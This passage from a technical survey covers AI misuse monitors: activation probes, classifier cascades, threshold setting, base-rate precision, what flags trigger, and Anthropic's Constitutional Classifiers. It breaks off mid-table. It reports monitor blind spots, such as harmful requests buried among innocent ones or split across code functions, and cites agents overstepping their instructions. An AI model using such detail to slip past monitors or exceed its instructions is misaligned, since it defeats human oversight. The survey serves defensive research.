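miss rate = m_p + (1 − m_p) · m_c

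false positive rate = f_p · f_c

With m_c at 10% and f_c at 2%, the system misses 19% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Compared with the probe alone, adding the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of fifty but nearly doubles the misses. A cascade built on the first rule can remove the probe's false alarms, but it cannot catch an attack that the probe alone would miss at the same threshold.

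The usual remedy is to lower the probe's threshold, because a false alarm at the first stage now uses some extra computation instead of blocking a user. If a lower threshold cuts the probe's misses to 2% and raises its false positive rate to 30%, the system misses 11.8% of harmful requests and flags 0.6% of harmless ones. However, it escalates 30% of all traffic, about six times as much as before. McKenzie and colleagues argue that their own probes miss too much at a 1% false positive rate to work alone, but catch substantially more at 20% to 40%, rates an operator could accept in a first filter.

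These calculations keep the classifier's error rates constant, which is optimistic. The harmless requests that a probe wrongly flags may also be hard for a language model to classify, and lowering the probe's threshold changes the mix of cases that reach the model.

The middle-band rule has the same limit at its lower threshold and adds another at the upper one, where the probe's false alarms become final. The median rule can recover some low-scoring attacks, as it could for the request at 0.30, but how well it works depends on how common attacks are. If half of the cases are harmful, the median lies roughly where harmful and harmless scores meet. If one case in a thousand is harmful, the median case is an ordinary request, so the rule uses its limited calls to the larger classifier on ordinary requests while the probe alone decides the most suspicious ones.

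### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues carried out the most detailed public comparison of probes and language models as the two stages of a monitor. They aimed to detect high-stakes conversations, a broader category than misuse because the user may be doing nothing wrong. For example, a resident's question about how to gather evidence against a polluting factory counts as high-stakes, but a teacher's question about how to revive interest in a school compost heap does not.

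Both examples come from the training data, which GPT-4o wrote. It generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same subject area and kinds of people. For each situation it wrote a short text, such as a question to a chatbot, in English, French, German or Hindi and in one of several tones. GPT-4o also rated each text for stakes from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped texts rated 4 to 7 and those where GPT-4o had low confidence, which left about 8,000.

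The six test sets differ a lot from this material. They are people's conversations with a chatbot, medical reports, doctor-patient dialogues, social media posts about mental health, prompts written to provoke harmful answers, and conversations in which a model uses tools. The last set is itself synthetic, but the other five contain text from people. The researchers again removed ambiguous cases and balanced each set so that half the cases were high-stakes. Both steps make the test easier to interpret but less like real traffic.

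GPT-4o labelled the test sets too, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. To check this, the researchers rated 20 examples from each set themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of the labels and with each other on only 78%. GPT-4o's labels are therefore about as good as a person's, but "high stakes" is a loose enough concept that people often disagree about it.

#### Probes against language models

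The attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 across the six test sets, compared with 0.913 for a probe on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for one on Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out synthetic data, the score was above 0.99, so the probe lost some performance on unfamiliar text but kept most of it. A classifier based only on word statistics did much worse on the test sets, which suggests that the probe had learned more than which words are alarming.

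The researchers compared the probe with six Llama and Gemma models prompted to classify the conversation. Some of the models refused to discuss certain texts, so the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to two fixed answers, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", instead of having it write one. They also fine-tuned the four smaller models on the same synthetic data as the probe.

The probe beat the 1-billion-parameter models and the fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest prompted models did better than the probe. The paper gives the prompted Llama-3.3-70B a mean AUROC of 0.929 in one place and 0.970 in another without explaining the difference, so its lead over the probe is somewhere between 1 and 5 points. The paper also gives two scores for the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, 0.877, which is below the probe's score, and 0.916, which is level with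 it.

The results also differed greatly between test sets, which the averages don't show. The probe beat every language model except Llama-3.3-70B on the prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but it did worse than all of them on the mental health posts, partly because it flagged very short posts with no context, such as "What's the schedule?"

#### The million-fold saving

McKenzie and colleagues describe their probe as around a million times more efficient than language models that perform comparably. This figure comes from counting operations per token. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, and they count two operations per number for the attention probe, or 16,384 per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which is 16 billion for Llama-3.1-8B, or about 980,000 times as many as the probe. The ratio is 8.5 million for Llama-3.3-70B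 and about 120,000 for a model with 1 billion parameters.

The operation count for the attention probe looks too low by a factor of two, because the probe needs two weighted sums per token and the paper counts multiplications and additions separately for the language models. The difference hardly matters at this scale. It matters more that the count assumes the operator is already running Llama-3.3-70B to answer the user. The count also leaves out the compute used for training.

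#### Adapting the probe with 32 examples

The extra examples that let the probe outperform the prompted Llama-3.3-70B came from separate development data, which four of the test sets had. The researchers trained the synthetic-data probe for 20 more passes over a sample of 32 or more examples, half high-stakes and half low-stakes. Training on synthetic data first still helped with 256 new examples, but it helped less as the sample grew.

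This is encouraging for an operator who can label a few dozen real conversations. But the probe had an advantage in the comparison, because the researchers did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples. They used the development data only to choose the best of four prompts for the prompted models. A language model fine-tuned on real conversations might have stayed ahead.

#### Results of the cascade

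The researchers also wrote roughly 100 prompts by hand to find the probe's weaknesses. The probe flagged a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". It gave lower scores to high-stakes requests hidden among innocent ones, such as a request for a Barcelona itinerary followed by one for instructions on harassing people in the street. A cascade can easily correct the first kind of mistake, but it can correct the second only if the score is in the range that the software escalates.

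McKenzie and colleagues tested the cascade by passing the cases nearest the median probe score to a language model. They varied the share passed on from 10% to 100% and measured the mean AUROC each time. With most of the language models, the cascade did better than either the probe or the language model alone. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest example. When it judged only the 40% of cases nearest the median, the cascade was as accurate as the model judging every case, with 40% of the computation. Combining the probe with the prompted Llama-3.3-70B did not beat that model's own best result, but came close with much less computation.

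A second classifier can help even when it is worse than the probe. The fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B performed worse than the probe, but averaging their scores worked better than either alone, presumably because they made different mistakes. Combining the probe with the prompted Gemma-3-1B, however, gave much worse results than the probe alone.

The researchers tried other designs, such as escalating the highest scores or replacing the probe's score with the classifier's, and found that the median rule with averaging worked most consistently. But they don't recommend it for a deployed system, where a high-stakes label would be a reason to examine a conversation further, not the final answer. The balanced test sets also call for caution, because in a balanced set the median score tends to fall near the boundary between the two classes. The results support combining the two kinds of monitor more strongly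 than they support using the median to choose which cases to escalate.

### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues used the middle-band rule. They first centered the band on the probe's threshold, but this wastes compute if the probe is more reliable at one end than the other. They therefore set the band's two edges independently and searched for the best pair at each level of compute.

Their method starts from a system that sends every prompt to the language model and then gives prompts back to the probe, beginning with the most extreme scores. Giving back the k prompts with the lowest scores saves k calls to the model and changes the total error by

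L(k) = Σ (probe's error − model's error), summed over those k prompts

where the probe's verdict on all of them is "harmless". A matching function R(k) covers the highest scores, where the verdict is "harmful". At each step, the method takes prompts from whichever end adds less error per call saved.

The added error can be negative, in which case the cascade beats the larger model. Suppose the 1,000 lowest-scoring prompts contain one attack, which Flash would catch, and three harmless prompts that Flash would wrongly flag. Letting the probe pass all 1,000 adds one miss and removes three false alarms. This would be a large improvement on the team's error measure, which weights false alarms on everyday prompts heavily.

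An operator whose budget falls between two settings could switch between them at random, using one for, say, 30% of prompts and the other for the rest. The team shows that the setting with the lowest error never requires random switching. This is useful because random switching would let an attacker resend a prompt until it got the more lenient treatment.

The best cascade paired the selected probe with Flash and deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash. Its weighted error was lower than that of the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). The improvement depends on deferring the right prompts, because deferring a random 8% would give an expected error of 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04%, or about 2.59%, barely better than the probe alone. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error again.

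The error bars overlap for most settings, so the study does not establish that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. The thresholds are another reason for doubt, because the paper says in one place that the team set them on validation data and in another that it swept through them and read the results directly off the test data. The team considers the second method harmless because only one parameter varied, but picking the lowest point on a test curve tends to make the result look better than it is.

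The cascade's cost is also uncertain. The main text gives a deferral rate of 8%, an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting, and the introduction puts the cost at roughly one-fiftieth of Flash's. Under the cost formula, one-fiftieth would correspond to deferring 2% of prompts if those prompts were of average length. They may have been shorter, but the paper does not reconcile the figures. It is more certain that the cascade achieves about the same accuracy as Flash at less than a tenth of the cost, since all three figures support this.

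A more expensive model is a poor second stage if it is no better at the specific task. As the second model, Flash gave a lower error than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the team counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

### Escalating the cases where it helps

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) disputes the assumption behind the middle-band and median rules that a second opinion is most useful when the probe's score is uncertain. Suppose two requests both score 0.55, and the larger classifier would get one right and the other wrong. The software escalates both because their scores are equally uncertain, but only one of the calls improves the result.

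The paper's alternative is a second probe trained on the same activations. This delegation-value probe predicts how much better the classifier's score would be than the first probe's, and the software escalates the cases with the largest predicted benefit. The method decides on each case as it arrives, with a probabilistic guarantee on either the cost or the safety performance. On four safety datasets, it did better across much of the budget range than escalating by uncertainty. It also found useful cases to escalate within groups where the classifier was worse than the probe on average.

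If one extra classifier helps, a longer chain might help more. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, studied this in question-answering cascades, where a cheaper language model passes the queries it is unsure about to the next model. In the best arrangement, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of additional cost is the same at every handover between models. If it were higher at one handover, the operator could improve accuracy at the same cost by escalating more queries there and fewer elsewhere. The Gemini team uses similar reasoning in its search when comparing the two ends of the band.

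Bouchard tested cascades drawn from eight models on five benchmarks. Cascades of two models beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never more than 0.43 points. Imperfect confidence scores seem to be part of the reason, because longer cascades became worthwhile on four of the five benchmarks when simulated scores closely tracked each model's correctness. The result is a reason to get the first escalation right before adding a third stage, although these cascades were not safety monitors.

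### Adding terms to a single probe

A cascade can also consist entirely of probes. The truncated polynomial classifier in *Beyond Linear Probes* starts as an ordinary linear probe and adds terms only when the score is uncertain. The operator doesn't need a separate language model, and the extra stages take little compute.

A linear probe adds up evidence from each number in the activation separately. The next term adds evidence from pairs of numbers multiplied together, the one after that from groups of three, and so on. A product can capture a combination. If one number were high for text about explosives and another for step-by-step instructions, their product would be large only when both were present. Giving every combination its own weight would require far too many weights, so the paper uses a compressed form:

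s = b + w · z + Σ_(k=2..n) Σ_(r=1..R) λ_(k,r) (u_(k,r) · z)^k

Here z is the average of the activations over all tokens, b + w · z is the linear probe, and n is the number of terms. Each term of degree k takes R weighted sums of the entries of z, raises each sum to the power k, and adds the results with weights λ. The experiments used R = 64 and up to five terms.

The researchers train the polynomial's terms one at a time. They fit the linear probe first, freeze it, train the second term to improve the combined score, freeze that, and continue. The polynomial can then be cut off after any term and still be a usable classifier. When they trained all the terms at once, the shortened versions were unreliable.

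In use, the software computes the linear score and applies the sigmoid. It stops if the result is at or below a limit τ, or at or above 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. With τ = 0.2, for example, a linear score of s = 0.4 gives 0.60 after the sigmoid, which is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the software continues. If the second term adds 2.0, the total of 2.4 gives 0.92, and the software stops and flags the prompt. This applies the middle-band rule at each step, so it also misses harmful prompts with very low linear scores, because the software stops at the first check without flagging them.

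The researchers tested the method on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to deceive a classifier. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught.

| Model monitored | Linear probe | Small neural network | Five-term polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
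| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial scored higher than both alternatives on all four models, but by small margins. It beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points overall, and by as much as 10% for some categories of harmful prompt on some models. Adding more terms did not always improve the score. All of the probes lost about 10 points or more between the validation data and the test data, so the drop on unfamiliar prompts was far larger than the overall gain from the extra terms.

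The cascaded version often matched the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. The average stays this low only if the linear probe can classify most prompts alone. For Gemma-3-27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and each extra term adds about 344,000, so the average doubles once 1.6% of prompts need a second term. Even the full polynomial, with about 1.4 million parameters, is tiny next to a language model, so a higher share would add little to the total computation.

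A larger limitation is that every term uses the same averaged activation, so extra terms cannot undo the dilution that affects mean probes on long prompts. A text classifier does not depend on that average. *Beyond Linear Probes* presents the two approaches as complementary and suggests adding a language model as a further stage after the last term.

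## Setting the threshold and choosing what a flag triggers

The operator has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to a case that scores above it, whether the score comes from one probe or a cascade. The two choices depend on each other, because an operator can accept many more false alarms if each one adds a line to a log than if each one cuts off a customer.

### Setting a threshold from harmless traffic

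Operators usually start by deciding what share of ordinary users they are willing to disturb. They run the monitor on a large pool of ordinary conversations, sort the scores, and set the threshold so that only that share lies above it. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. In a pool of 100,000 conversations, that puts the threshold just below the 100th highest score. Operators use harmful examples only afterwards, to measure how many attacks the monitor catches at that threshold.

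The pool has to be large because the threshold depends on its few highest scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a minimum size. Suppose the operator tolerates a false positive rate of α and sets the threshold at the highest of m harmless scores. That threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to miss the top-scoring share α of harmless traffic, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. To keep this probability at or below δ, the operator needs

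m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

With δ = 0.05, a false positive limit of 5% requires 59 harmless cases, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995, and a limit of 0.05% requires 5,990. The cases must be independent, so a thousand steps from one agent's task do not count as a thousand cases. One of Gao's tests, on an agent that operates a website, had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a 10% limit requires 29, so Gao set no threshold for that test.

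For agents, false alarms build up over the steps of a task. If each harmless step independently has a probability p of causing a false alarm, the probability of at least one in a task of n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A rate of 5% per step becomes 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. The operator can avoid this by setting the threshold on the highest score in each harmless task, but the monitor then catches less. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe on the open model Qwen3-32B caught 31 of 38 calls in which an agent leaked information, using a threshold that allowed alarms on about 5% of harmless calls, but it caught only 8 with a threshold set on whole episodes.

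A threshold that suits one group of users can be wrong for another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations. After a linear probe was reset to flag 1% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, it let through 326 of 344 test requests, up from 270. Gao found a similar gap on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, where a threshold meant to keep the false alarm rate below 10% produced a rate of 18.7%. An operator therefore needs to keep measuring the flag rate after launch.

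### Why most flags are false

Suppose that a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.05% and a false negative rate of 10%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful requests. It also flags 0.05% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 500. Only 90 of the 590 flags are right, or about 15%. This share is the monitor's precision. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

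precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

Precision is low because harmful requests are rare, an effect that *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes as the base-rate trap. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of 64%, and if only ten were, less than 2%. On a balanced test set, where half of the cases are harmful, its precision would be above 99.9%. Measuring precision on such a set therefore gives a developer almost no information about what share of live flags will be correct.

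Even if the monitor caught all 100 attacks, precision would rise only to 17%. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 26%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one flag per 11,000 harmless requests. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but also makes the monitor miss more attacks. If the monitor caught only 50 of the 100 attacks at a false positive rate of 0.01%, a third of its flags would be correct and half of the attacks would get through.

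A precision of 15% may still be good enough. The monitor raises about 5.6 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, so acting on its flags makes sense if stopping one such request prevents more harm than 5.6 false alarms cause. For help with a biological weapon, that is easily true if a false alarm leaves one question unanswered, but less clearly true if it closes someone's account. The weighted error in the Gemini study expresses this kind of judgement as a single number.

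In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were unlikely to be dangerous.

Retraining can reduce both kinds of error at once. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company then rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained it, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it published no miss rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new classifier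 misses more of them than the old one did.

### What a flag can trigger

The table lists the main actions, from the mildest for the user to those that interrupt the work.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Deadline for the verdict | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the case | Storage, perhaps an analyst's time | None | Usually nothing |
| Escalate to a larger classifier | One more classifier call, a short delay | Before the reply or action goes ahead | Nothing |
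| Hold for human review | A reviewer's time, a long wait | Before the reply or action goes ahead | That the request is waiting |
| Switch to another model | A weaker answer | Before the reply, or partway through | Which model answered, and why |
| Refuse | No answer | Before the first word | That the system refused |
| Stop a response midway | The rest of the answer | Within a few tokens of the harmful part | That the answer was cut off |
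| Block a tool call | A retry or a failed step | Before the call runs | Often nothing, because the agent receives the denial |

Logging lets an operator look for patterns across many weak signals, but it cannot prevent harm from the request it records. The logs also contain private conversations, so Gao recommends restricting access to them and keeping them only briefly.

When precision is low, human reviewers spend most of their time on harmless requests. At five minutes per flag, reviewing the 590 flags in the example takes 49 hours, 42 of them on harmless requests. People also pay less attention when nearly everything they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request for approval with a clearly dangerous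 command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated text classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting the classifier, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Trained reviewers who see only flagged cases would probably do better, but five out of six of their cases would still be harmless.

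Users can be charged for refused requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company charges for some requests it blocks before any output, including those blocked by its biology classifiers, to deter coordinated attacks. It does not charge for blocks at that stage in categories where false alarms are more common. If a classifier stops an answer midway, the user pays for the prompt and the text already written. Developers who call the model from their own software also need to check for refusals. An Anthropic billing guide shows that a blocked request returns the usual HTTP success code, with a separate field that marks the refusal.

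Switching a flagged request to another model makes a false alarm less disruptive. When a cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Claude Opus 5, for example, the system sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. But the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation at that point, it may trigger the classifier again.

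Telling users about an intervention matters because they cannot contest one they don't know about. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less effective on requests related to developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, described by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, the company apologised and replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

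Blocking a tool call leaves the agent free to try something else. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a text classifier checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. A quick first pass wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second pass with written reasoning reduces this to 0.4%. Even at 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 checked calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if the calls are independent. Ending the session at every flag would make long tasks impractical, so the system returns the denial to the agent, which usually finds another route. The system brings in the user after three denials in a row or twenty in total. The classifier still missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, but that estimate is based on only 52 cases.

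### Reading the prompt, the response or the next action

A monitor that reads only the prompt can act before the model answers, but it has to judge the request without seeing the answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. The pieces looked harmless in the prompt, but the attack often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the model put them together.

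The team therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the response in small batches of tokens, using the prompt as context. People hired to attack the system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system that used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response. The rate fell by about half, but two weaknesses are too few for a precise comparison, and the two systems protected different models. Both systems used text classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to a probe.

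A monitor that reads the response as it streams has to classify unfinished text. Two answers can share a harmless opening paragraph before one of them turns harmful, yet the training label covers the whole answer. Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scores highest, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless without penalty. A flag raised partway through an answer comes too late to block text already on the screen. An operator can reduce how much harmful text users see by holding back the latest sentences until the monitor has checked them, though this delays the output.

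The most important time to check an agent is just before a tool call, because actions such as deleting a database or sending an email can't always be undone. By then the monitor can use everything the agent has read, including any web page with hidden instructions. A probe is fast enough to run at this point. Gao found that copying one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request, and 0.067% when the model processed eight at once. A larger classifier takes longer, so it helps to check only the actions that can do damage. Claude Code's auto mode lets an agent read files and edit those inside its project without calling the classifier, which also prevents false alarms on those actions.

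### When an accurate alarm does not help

Refusing a harmful request works whenever the flag is correct, but interrupting an agent that seems likely to fail at a legitimate task helps only if the agent then continues and does better than it would have without the interruption.

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested whether accurate warnings of failure make agents more successful. Their predictor was a text classifier, not an activation probe. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at the benchmarks HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and GAIA (research tasks with tools). They labelled each attempt by whether it succeeded. The predictor reached an AUROC of 0.936 on tasks it had not seen.

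The researchers then let the predictor interrupt three agents, up to three times per task, whenever the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%. In one version, rollback, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the other, the software kept the action and added a warning to the agent's context. They also tested both versions on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores where the agents usually fail. The table gives success rates for the agents alone and with rollback, using the predictor's raw scores.

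| Agent | HotPotQA alone | with rollback | GAIA alone | with rollback | ALFWorld alone | with rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

Interruptions lowered MiniMax's score by 26 percentage points on HotPotQA and by more than 30 on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld with warnings instead of rollback. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so the smaller losses there could be due to chance.

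Whether interruption helps depends on three rates. If p is the share of tasks the agent fails alone, r the share of those failures that interruption rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins, then

change in success rate = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Interruption helps only if the agent's failure rate p is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failures it rescues and d is the share of successes it ruins. In a trial of 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time, and interruption rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%, and these rates imply a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. If the agent had failed only half of the time, with the same r and d, interruption would have lowered its success rate by 22 points.

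Most of the damage came from interrupting agents that already had the answer. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After three interruptions it replied in Chinese characters instead, which counted as wrong. According to the paper, whenever a success turned into a failure, the agent on its own had solved the task within its first two steps. MiniMax often used up its allowed steps after being interrupted, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

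Despite its high AUROC, the predictor also interrupted many runs that would have succeeded. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone answered 58 correctly, yet the predictor interrupted 78 runs at least three times each. Only 42 runs would have failed without interruption, so at least 36 of those 78 would have succeeded. Interruption rescued 7 runs and ruined 11.

The researchers tried six thresholds for Qwen on HotPotQA, but even with the best one, the model did 3 points worse than without interruption. At its usual threshold, the predictor gave a success rate of 51%, compared with 49% for interrupting equally often at random steps. Even an ideal predictor that interrupted only runs bound to fail would have added 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have added 6.7 to 11.0 points.

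The success rates are stronger evidence than the paper's explanation of why the agents differ. The paper reports 7.3 ruined runs per rescued run for MiniMax, but its table lists 62 ruined and 61 rescued, and such nearly equal counts could not produce a loss of 26 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating p, r and d in a trial of 50 to 100 tasks before turning interruption on. That is sensible, but if the agent rarely succeeds, the trial will include very few successes from which to estimate d.

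A monitor can also flag a failure correctly and still trigger the wrong response. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, point out that a coding agent may fail because the problem is hard, because the model is weak, or because this attempt went badly. Retrying is the right response only to a bad attempt. If the model is weak, the system should switch to a stronger one, and if the problem defeats most models, it should stop or ask a person.

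Shi and Assunção tested predictors that read the text of seven models' attempts at 500 software problems. The predictors had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the same problem reached 0.92. After controlling for problem difficulty and the model's general ability, they found that the predictors added nothing measurable. The predictors therefore tend to flag hard problems, where a retry is least likely to work. An activation probe might detect a bad attempt that the text does not reveal, but this study did not test one.

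Stopping a run that is likely to fail can still save computation. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which activation probes ended unpromising runs early, so agents generated much less text. It also describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a text-based system that restarted such runs and used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens at a 5% false positive rate. Shi and Assunção report that restarting from scratch raised that system's success rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

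## Monitors in deployed products

Anthropic and Google both use activation probes in publicly available products. Anthropic has published much more about its system, mainly in three papers from January 2025 to January 2026. Over that year, its monitor changed from a pair of language models to a probe backed by one language model, and the extra computation it required fell from about 24% to roughly 1%.

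### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost every question in a dangerous field. These are much more dangerous than a single safeguard failure because making a weapon takes many steps. A novice who gets one harmful answer still lacks the other steps, and usually cannot tell whether that answer is correct.

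The defence consisted of two text classifiers, one for the user's prompt and one for Claude's answer. The answer classifier rescored the answer after every token, so the system could stop it partway through. The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training wrote example requests and answers for the rules, and the researchers translated and paraphrased these to vary them. When a new danger arises, a developer can change the rules and generate new training data. Anthropic later trained its probes on data from the same process.

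The paper covers two versions of the system, and its best-known figures come from both. The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did.

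The version meant for practical use ran on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It raised the share of refused requests on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation. Its robustness was measured with an automated test, in which the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The 3,000 hours of human attacks are therefore weak evidence of how robust the version with the acceptable refusal rate is. According to Anthropic's 2026 summary of the project, one universal jailbreak was also found in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

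### Reusing the model's computation

Most of the 23.7% overhead came from running separate language models over text that Claude had already processed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how much of that computation a classifier could reuse from Claude. They classified only prompts, which make up the vast majority of the tokens a service handles.

Besides probes, researchers have tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. The copy takes its input from the layers below, which the model has to run anyway, and the original last layer still produces the answer. This gives the classifier more capacity than a linear probe without changing the model that users talk to.

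The researchers trained both designs on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 2,500 from people who had attacked the earlier classifiers. For comparison, they fine-tuned four smaller language models, which would add 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% to the cost of running the main model.

The retrained layer did about as well as the 25% model, with a compute overhead of around 4%. A linear probe with an exponential moving average performed between the 2% and 9% models and added almost no compute. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language model. Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the size and structure of its models confidential.

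On data like its training set, the retrained layer had a much higher loss than a fully trained small model that did equally well on the test prompts. The researchers think the larger model's activations help the classifier handle unfamiliar attacks, an advantage that ordinary validation data would not show.

Both designs also worked as the first stage of a cascade with the largest classifier as the second, cutting the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. In some settings the cascade was slightly more accurate than the largest classifier alone, for the same reason that the Gemini probe could correct some of Flash's errors. The researchers warn that this gain might disappear if an attacker looks for prompts that the first stage reliably passes.

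None of the people whose attacks are in the test set knew about or had access to these detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. Anthropic claims the opposite in its 2026 summary, that an attacker can manipulate the model's output more easily than its internal representations. Anthropic's later tests with human attackers do not settle the question because they combined a probe with a text classifier.

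### Scoring an unfinished answer

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published Constitutional Classifiers++ in January 2026, and it later appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their probe scores the whole exchange, including the answer as the model writes it, so it needs a training loss that does not penalize it for giving low scores to the harmless opening of an exchange that later becomes harmful.

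The 2025 answer classifier learned to predict the final label from every partial answer. When a harmful and a harmless answer share an opening, this training pushes the opening's score towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues avoided this by changing how the scores and losses combine.

At each token, their probe takes the activations from all layers and computes a weighted sum z_t. During training, the software averages this with the sums for the 15 tokens before it:

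s_t = (1/16) · (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15))

Like the rolling windows in the Gemini study, this limits the effect of a single odd token. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in the team's tests, and much longer ones did worse.

The training loss then gives more weight to the positions with high scores:

loss = Σ_t w_t · BCE(y, σ(s_t)), where w_t = exp(s_t/τ) / Σ_k exp(s_k/τ)

BCE is the cross-entropy loss for one position, y is the label for the whole exchange, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate the softmax weighting. The team used τ = 1.

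For example, an answer might have only four scored positions, with scores of −4, −4, −4 and +4. The table compares the loss from a plain average over the positions with the softmax-weighted loss.

| Label of the answer | Plain average | Softmax-weighted |
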